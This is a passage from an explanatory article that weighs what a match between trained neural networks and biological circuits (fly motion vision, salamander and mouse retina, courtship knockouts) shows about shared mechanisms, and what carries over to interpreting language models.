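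Dhawan's tuning test compared each reduced model with its own full version. Across eight subtypes in 50 models, only 190 of the 400 preferred directions were within 45° of the fly's, where chance would give 100. In the ten models with the lowest recorded task error, the figure was 51 of 80. If a model's T4 cell prefers downward motion but the real cell prefers upward motion, a method can correctly explain the model's preference without explaining the fly's.

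Behaving like the animal is weak evidence that a model resembles it internally. In one test of the reverse-phi illusion, with a pattern that repeated every 90° and moved at 65.7° per second, the output of 37 of the 50 flyvis models reversed direction. The same happened in all ten of the small and medium convolutional networks, which have none of the fly's wiring.

Neither kind of network reproduced the fly's turning response to a stationary gradient. Dhawan had predicted that at least 35 flyvis models would signal motion in the fly's turning direction, and that this direction would reverse when the gradient was reversed. Only three models did this for each orientation of the gradient, and none did it for both. The typical response was less than 3% as strong as the response to a moving grating. None of the convolutional networks passed the test.

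Dhawan also searched for the smallest change to a moving pattern that would reverse the direction a network output. At two medium contrasts, reversing flyvis's output required changes about twice as large as those needed for a convolutional network with the same number of parameters, but much of this advantage disappeared in comparisons with larger convolutional networks. Flyvis and the convolutional networks differ in training, feedback and readout as well as wiring, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the wiring.

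The difference between model and animal also limits the use of biological knowledge to grade interpretability methods. The standard account of the fly's motion pathway does not include TmY15, so a researcher who graded a method by that account would mark it wrong for selecting TmY15, even though the method would have been right in most of the models where Dhawan's search succeeded. The connectome links the result to a named cell, which makes it a prediction about the animal. Experimenters could test it by silencing TmY15 in living flies while recording from T4 and T5.

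## What a match with a known circuit shows about a learned system

When a trained network resembles a biological circuit, it is tempting to conclude that the two work in the same way. Someone who finds units that respond like the fly's T4 cells, for example, may conclude that the network detects motion as the fly does. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The network and the circuit share a property.
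2. The designers did not build the property into the network.
3. Few other mechanisms would produce it.
4. Biologists understand the mechanism that produces it in the animal.
5. The network developed under conditions similar to the animal's.

The conclusion is that the network probably uses the animal's mechanism. Modest doubts about each premise add up. If each of the five premises has an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The conclusion could still be correct if a premise is false, but the match would then be a poor reason to believe it.

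### What a match measures

Researchers use the word "match" for at least four kinds of similarity.

| Kind of match | What researchers compare | How two systems can match and still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wiring | Which units connect, and how many inputs each has | Unmeasured gains and time constants can make the same wiring behave differently |
| Single-cell tuning | The responses of one unit and one identified neuron | Different inputs can produce the same tuning |
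| Regression | A neuron's responses and the best weighted sum of many units | No single unit has to resemble the neuron |
| Whole activity patterns | Which stimuli each population represents as similar | The populations can divide the same information among their cells differently |

Regression and whole-pattern scores are common in studies of large brain areas, where nobody knows which unit should correspond to which neuron. In regression, the researcher finds the best weights with some of the stimuli, then measures how well the weighted sum predicts the neuron's responses to the rest. A widely used score for whole patterns is centred kernel alignment (CKA):

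CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

*X* is a table of the model's responses, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and *Y* is the same table for the animal's neurons. Each column has its average subtracted, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose a model has two units whose activities, *A* and *B*, vary independently and by the same amount, and an animal has two neurons whose activities are *A* + *B* and *A* − *B*. Regression predicts both neurons perfectly and CKA is 1, although no unit correlates more strongly than 0.71 with either neuron. If the neurons' activities are *A* and 3*B* instead, regression is still perfect, but CKA falls to 0.78 because the second neuron now accounts for most of the population's variation.

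Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested whether such scores can recover a known architecture. They used an artificial network in place of the brain and tried to identify its architecture from the activity of 3,000 units in each layer. The six candidates included ordinary convolutional networks, a recurrent network called CORnet-S, and a vision transformer, which uses attention to combine information from different parts of an image. In every test, one candidate had the same architecture as the network being identified, usually with different random starting weights. The networks had no noise, so the test was easier than an experiment on an animal.

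With regression, the correct architecture scored highest for most layers but not all. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the recurrent network CORnet-S scored highest. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain area might have concluded that the area relies on recurrent connections. CKA ranked the correct architecture first in every case, although some other architectures scored nearly as high.

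Scientists are unlikely to have the brain's exact architecture among their candidates, so Han and colleagues also removed the exact match and tested whether they could tell if a hidden network used convolution or attention. They compared it with 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers. Across three hidden networks, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly in 15 layers with CKA and in 10 with regression. Even where the averages differed, the groups often overlapped, so a study with only a few candidates could easily choose the wrong type.

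The choice of images also affected the result. To measure how clearly a score separated the right architecture from the wrong ones, the researchers calculated

(score of the right one − average score of the others) / (score of the right one + average score of the others)

If the right architecture scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, this index is 0.14. The index was higher for photographs and realistic synthetic objects than for images of texture and noise, which researchers often use to compare models of early visual areas. It also tended to be higher in deeper layers.

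When Han and colleagues compared models with recordings from the macaque visual system, very different architectures had nearly equal regression scores in most brain areas. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted the macaque's neurons about as well as it predicted the units of another AlexNet. This suggests that the scores are already close to the point where higher scores would no longer help to identify an architecture, not that the macaque's brain is an AlexNet.

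This test is limited because two architectures may learn the same representation. If they do, a score that does not distinguish them may still measure the representation correctly, but it is not evidence about the operations that produced that representation.

These results are the best reason to doubt the first premise, because a flexible score can make quite different systems look alike. Lappalainen and colleagues avoided much of this problem with flyvis by comparing each unit with one identified neuron, but a cell's tuning still does not show which inputs produce it.

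### From a match to a mechanism

Designers can favour a property without copying it. In some networks that developed grid cells, for example, the choice of readout favoured those cells. Every network has an architecture and a training method, so its designers always build something in. Researchers can test how much each choice matters by removing it, as Wang and colleagues did when they allowed negative weights.

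The premise about other mechanisms is harder to defend because no one can list them all, and even the flyvis networks, with identical wiring, learned more than one. Researchers can still make progress by looking for a measurement that would give different results under the known alternatives, such as T4c's preferred direction in flyvis. Each independent measurement on which the network matches the animal leaves fewer alternatives, whereas another score based on the same responses may add very little.

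Biologists may also know what a cell responds to without agreeing on how it produces that response. Experimenters still dispute the mechanism behind T4's tuning, so matching that tuning cannot show that a network uses the same mechanism. But if experimenters agree that delayed inhibition contributes, researchers can still check the network for delayed inhibition.

Evolution and development did not train animals by reducing error on a labelled data set. But the task and physical limits sometimes influence the resulting design more than the learning process does, so this difference is not always a serious problem. In *Identifying the constraints and redundancies shaping the retinal code*, Lindsey, Ganguli and Deny (2018) trained networks to recognize objects in natural images. When the early layers had many more units than the image had pixels, the units responded to edges at particular angles,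 like many neurons in the visual cortex. When the researchers severely limited the number of units, the units developed concentric receptive fields like the retina's, with a centre and a surround that have opposite effects. The retina faces a similar limit because the optic nerve has a limited number of fibres, but the second network's training was no more like an animal's than the first's.

The three main models in the earlier sections meet the premises to different degrees:

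| Premise | MothNet | Odour-trained network (Wang and colleagues) | Flyvis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared property | Random wiring into a large, sparsely active layer | One receptor type per channel, and few inputs per Kenyon cell | ON and OFF preferences, and direction selectivity in T4 and T5 |
| Not built in | False, because the designers copied it | Mostly true, but glomeruli depend on positive weights | False for the wiring, true for direction selectivity |
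| Few other mechanisms | Doubtful, since many methods can classify digits | Doubtful without positive weights, when mixed channels work equally well | Doubtful, since networks with reversed T4c cells do nearly as well |
| Understood in the animal | Well for sparse coding, less well for the moth's learning rule | Well for the wiring, less well for why each cell has about six inputs | Well for the tuning, though experimenters dispute how T4 produces it |
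| Similar conditions | Hardly, since it learns labelled digits from pixels | Partly, since the odours are artificial but the layers and signs resemble the fly's | Partly, since film clips resemble natural vision but a trained decoder replaces the rest of the brain |

MothNet fails the second premise, but the argument isn't needed to find out how MothNet works, because its designers gave it a sparse random code. The odour-trained network supports the argument better, but only for networks with similar constraints. For flyvis, the argument works best when it concerns a particular cell in a particular trained network and recordings have ruled out the known alternatives.

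Researchers can also test a suspected mechanism by ablation. If a network seems to use the fly's motion mechanism, they can remove the delayed inhibition and see whether direction selectivity disappears. The match is useful here mainly for choosing which mechanism to test.

### Hidden units that resembled unseen neurons

Some of the most impressive matches come from the retina, where physiologists can record from the intermediate cells as well as the output. Ganglion cells send the retina's output to the brain. Bipolar cells carry signals from the photoreceptors to the ganglion cells, and amacrine cells, which are mostly inhibitory, modify those signals.

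In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (2023), Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues recorded salamander ganglion cells during a 50-minute sequence of natural images that changed every second and jittered to imitate small eye movements. They then trained a three-layer network to reproduce the cells' firing. Each of its first two layers had eight types of unit, repeated across the image. The network predicted responses to new images almost as accurately as the cells' own variability allowed.

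The researchers next compared the hidden units with 43 interneurons from other salamander retinas. Seven were bipolar cells, 26 were amacrine cells and 10 could have been either. The network had not been trained on any of these recordings, which used a flickering random checkerboard as the stimulus instead of natural images. The researchers matched each interneuron to the most similar of the network's 16 unit types, without combining units as regression does.

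The best match between a unit and an interneuron was typically about as close as the best match between two real interneurons. Choosing the best of 16 candidates raises the correlation, but the comparison between real cells also used the best match. Networks with different random starting weights developed similar units. The unit types that most resembled real interneurons were also among the most consistent across networks fitted to different retinas.

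This is stronger evidence than a high regression score, because the researchers compared individual units with cells not used in the fitting. It also extends an earlier result from Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018), who fitted simpler, two-layer models to ganglion cells and found that the internal units had properties of bipolar cells (*Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*).

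The networks fitted to natural scenes also reproduced effects that physiologists had discovered with artificial stimuli. For instance, ganglion cells respond sooner to a larger change in brightness and fire a burst when a moving bar suddenly reverses. Networks fitted to random noise reproduced several of these effects much less well. None of the first networks could distinguish an object's motion from the background's, but networks later fitted to responses to films of swimming fish could. The match therefore depended on whether the training stimuli had engaged the relevant part of the retina.

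Maheswaranathan and colleagues caution that the network's layers do not necessarily correspond to bipolar and amacrine cells. A single unit can also excite some targets and inhibit others, whereas most retinal cells do only one or the other. The researchers expect that a network whose units could only excite or only inhibit would need more than eight unit types per layer.

### When the mechanism turned out to be different

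The retina studies reverse the argument, using a mechanism in the network to predict one in the animal. Experimenters later investigated one of these predictions, providing a rare test of the argument.

If a light flashes at regular intervals and then stops, some ganglion cells fire a large burst in response to the missing flash. When the interval increases from 100 to 150 milliseconds, the delay between the last flash and the burst also increases by about 50 milliseconds, so the burst still comes about the same time after the missing flash was due. A graph of the delay from the last flash against the interval has a slope of about 1.

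Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, used an attribution method to look for the cause in a retina network of the same design. Its first layer has 10,368 units, but a flash that fills the visual field affects all units of a type equally, so the researchers could treat them as eight types. They split the output *r* into eight contributions:

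r = a₁G₁ + a₂G₂ + … + a₈G₈

Each *a* is one type's response to the stimulus, and each *G* is the output's sensitivity to that type, averaged as the stimulus grows from zero to full strength. A type with a response of 4 and a *G* of 0.5 contributes 2 to the output. The contributions add up exactly to the network's response.

Three types were enough to explain the effect. An OFF type accounted for the small responses to the individual flashes, and two ON types together produced the burst. The first ON type reacts early and still carries traces of previous flashes, so it contributes more when the flashes are close together. The second reacts later and only to the last flash. When the flashes are further apart, the early contribution shrinks and the peak of the burst moves later. Tanaka and colleagues predicted that the retina does the same with three bipolar-cell pathways.

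Four years later, in a study with many of the same researchers, Maheswaranathan and colleagues attributed the effect to two OFF types and one ON type. The two studies may have labelled the types differently, since the earlier one considered each type's effect on the output when labelling it. To explain why stronger flashes produce faster responses, the earlier study proposed a fast OFF pathway and a slow ON pathway, while the later one proposed differences in timing between excitation and inhibition within both pathways. The later explanation fits the drug experiments better, because the OFF pathway still shows the effect when the ON pathway is blocked.

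Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells*, studied the missing-flash response in the mouse retina. They used strychnine to block signals from amacrine cells that release the transmitter glycine. The ganglion cells still responded with a burst, but its timing now hardly changed with the interval between flashes. Across 12 cells, the average slope of burst timing against flash interval fell from 1.13 to 0.07.

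The researchers could explain this with a model in which the glycine synapse weakens with repeated use. Rapid flashes leave the synapse weak, so it delays the burst only a little, while slower flashes give it time to recover, so the delay is longer. The model predicted that accurate timing requires enough flashes beforehand, and further recordings confirmed this. The drug experiment shows that glycine signals are necessary for the shift in timing, but the evidence that the synapse weakens is less direct. Biologists have not yet identified which amacrine cells are involved, according to the review *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*.

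*Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) cites this case as an example of a network that reproduced a phenomenon but suggested a misleading mechanism. Marre also worked on the mouse study, so this is not an independent assessment. The networks were fitted to salamander retinas, which may differ from mouse retinas, so a strychnine experiment on salamanders would be a fairer test. But the networks could not have learned a synapse that weakens with use, because their connection strengths are fixed after training. They had to reproduce the timing by other means, such as combining fast and slow responses.

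The network therefore produced accurate outputs, had hidden units like real interneurons, and responded correctly to a stimulus it had never encountered. Yet the explanation of the timing based on it was probably wrong, at least for the mouse. The problem is with the third premise, because a different mechanism could produce the same response. An experiment that disabled one part of the circuit revealed this, but more recordings of normal responses might not have.

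### Silencing the model and the fly together

Such experiments can also be part of the training. In *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) used knockout training to connect the units of a network to neurons in male fruit flies. They silenced 23 types of cells that carry visual signals from the optic lobe to the central brain, one type per group of flies. They then recorded 459 pairs of flies, each a male courting a female, including 75 pairs with unsilenced males.

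The network receives a reconstruction of what the male saw during the previous 300 milliseconds and predicts how he moves and sings. All the visual information passes through a narrow layer of 23 units, one for each silenced cell type. When the network trains on data from a male whose LC10a cells were silenced, for example, the program sets the LC10a unit to zero. The network can predict behaviour correctly in all the groups only if setting a unit to zero changes its predictions in the same way that silencing the matching cells changes the fly's behaviour.

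The researchers assigned units to cell types arbitrarily at the start and used no recordings of neural activity in training. They could therefore test the units against recordings from five of the cell types in living males. With naturalistic images of a moving female, the assigned units accounted for an average of about 35% of the variation in the corresponding cells' responses, after correction for noise. Networks trained without matching knockouts did worse, which suggests that silencing the cells helped establish the correspondence.

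When Cowley and colleagues used neural recordings to fit a weighted sum of all 23 units to each cell type, the figure rose to about 65%. The whole network therefore contained much more information about the cells than the assigned units alone. The increase also shows how much a regression score can overstate the match between individual units and cells. Some of the mismatch may have come from recording males that were held in place, while the males in the training data were courting.

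Removing one unit from the network usually had little effect on its predictions, while removing certain groups had a large effect, which suggested that many cell types contribute to courtship together. The researchers could silence any combination in the model, but they have not tested most of them in flies. Knockout training also cannot determine what a cell type responds to if silencing it does not noticeably change the fly's behaviour.

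The method provides good evidence about the third premise because it rules out networks that behave normally when intact but respond incorrectly when they lose a part. However, it applies only to the narrow layer. The parts before and after it are not modelled on the fly's circuits, so they may perform the same transformations as the fly in quite different ways.

### What carries over to large networks

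One of the three "speculative claims" in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is universality, the idea that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. The evidence included units that detect curves, found in several image-recognition networks. If universality holds generally, researchers could use a well-understood circuit to learn something about networks that nobody has examined.

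Tanaka and colleagues had earlier suggested a more limited version for models of the brain, in which networks fitted to the same phenomenon might share a small essential circuit while their other details depend on architecture and chance. The changing explanations of the missing-flash response are a reason for caution, but the consistent hidden units in the retina networks support part of the idea.

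In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated one language model's text embeddings into another's without any matched examples. This would be hard unless the models represented similar relationships between texts. But similar representations do not show that the models compute them in the same way, for the same reason that a high CKA score does not identify an architecture.

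*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on the same language model with different random starting weights. In one large example, only 30% of the features appeared in both autoencoders. Because the language model was the same, this is evidence against treating one autoencoder's features as the definitive list of the model's features. It does not show that different language models work differently.

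The small circuits that Dhawan found in flyvis in 2026 give more direct evidence about mechanisms. They shared the cell Mi1 but otherwise varied, even though the networks had the same wiring and task, which should have made agreement more likely than between two unrelated networks. This pattern fits the limited version of universality better than the idea that whole circuits recur.

Insect circuits may be a particularly poor guide to language models. Training adjusts the weights throughout a language model, whereas the wiring into Kenyon cells is largely fixed, so a Kenyon cell's lack of a nameable meaning is not evidence that a language model's units lack one. Insects also learn by local rules instead of from an output error. MothNet's task, recognizing ten digits, was also much smaller than that of large language models, which have billions of weights and have to continue almost any kind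 of text.

The difference in learning rules is the weakest of these objections, because Flyvis, the retina networks and the odour-trained network all learned by reducing an output error and still developed some of the animal's features. The difference in constraints is more serious. Ordinary language models lack the restriction to positive weights that glomeruli depended on in the odour-trained network, and they have no connectome that links their units to known cell types.

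Some results do not depend on the insect's particular circuit. For example, codes that overlap less should also reduce interference in a language model, as long as learning changes only the weights from active units. Researchers would still need to check whether a given language model uses such a code, which they can measure directly.

Weight-sparse transformers are language models with a strict limit on connections, which brings them closer to the conditions in an insect's brain. Their small circuits are easier to understand than those of dense models, but as with glomeruli, a circuit that forms under this limit may not form without it. To find out whether a dense model uses the same circuit, researchers would have to look for the circuit's steps in that model and test them by ablation.
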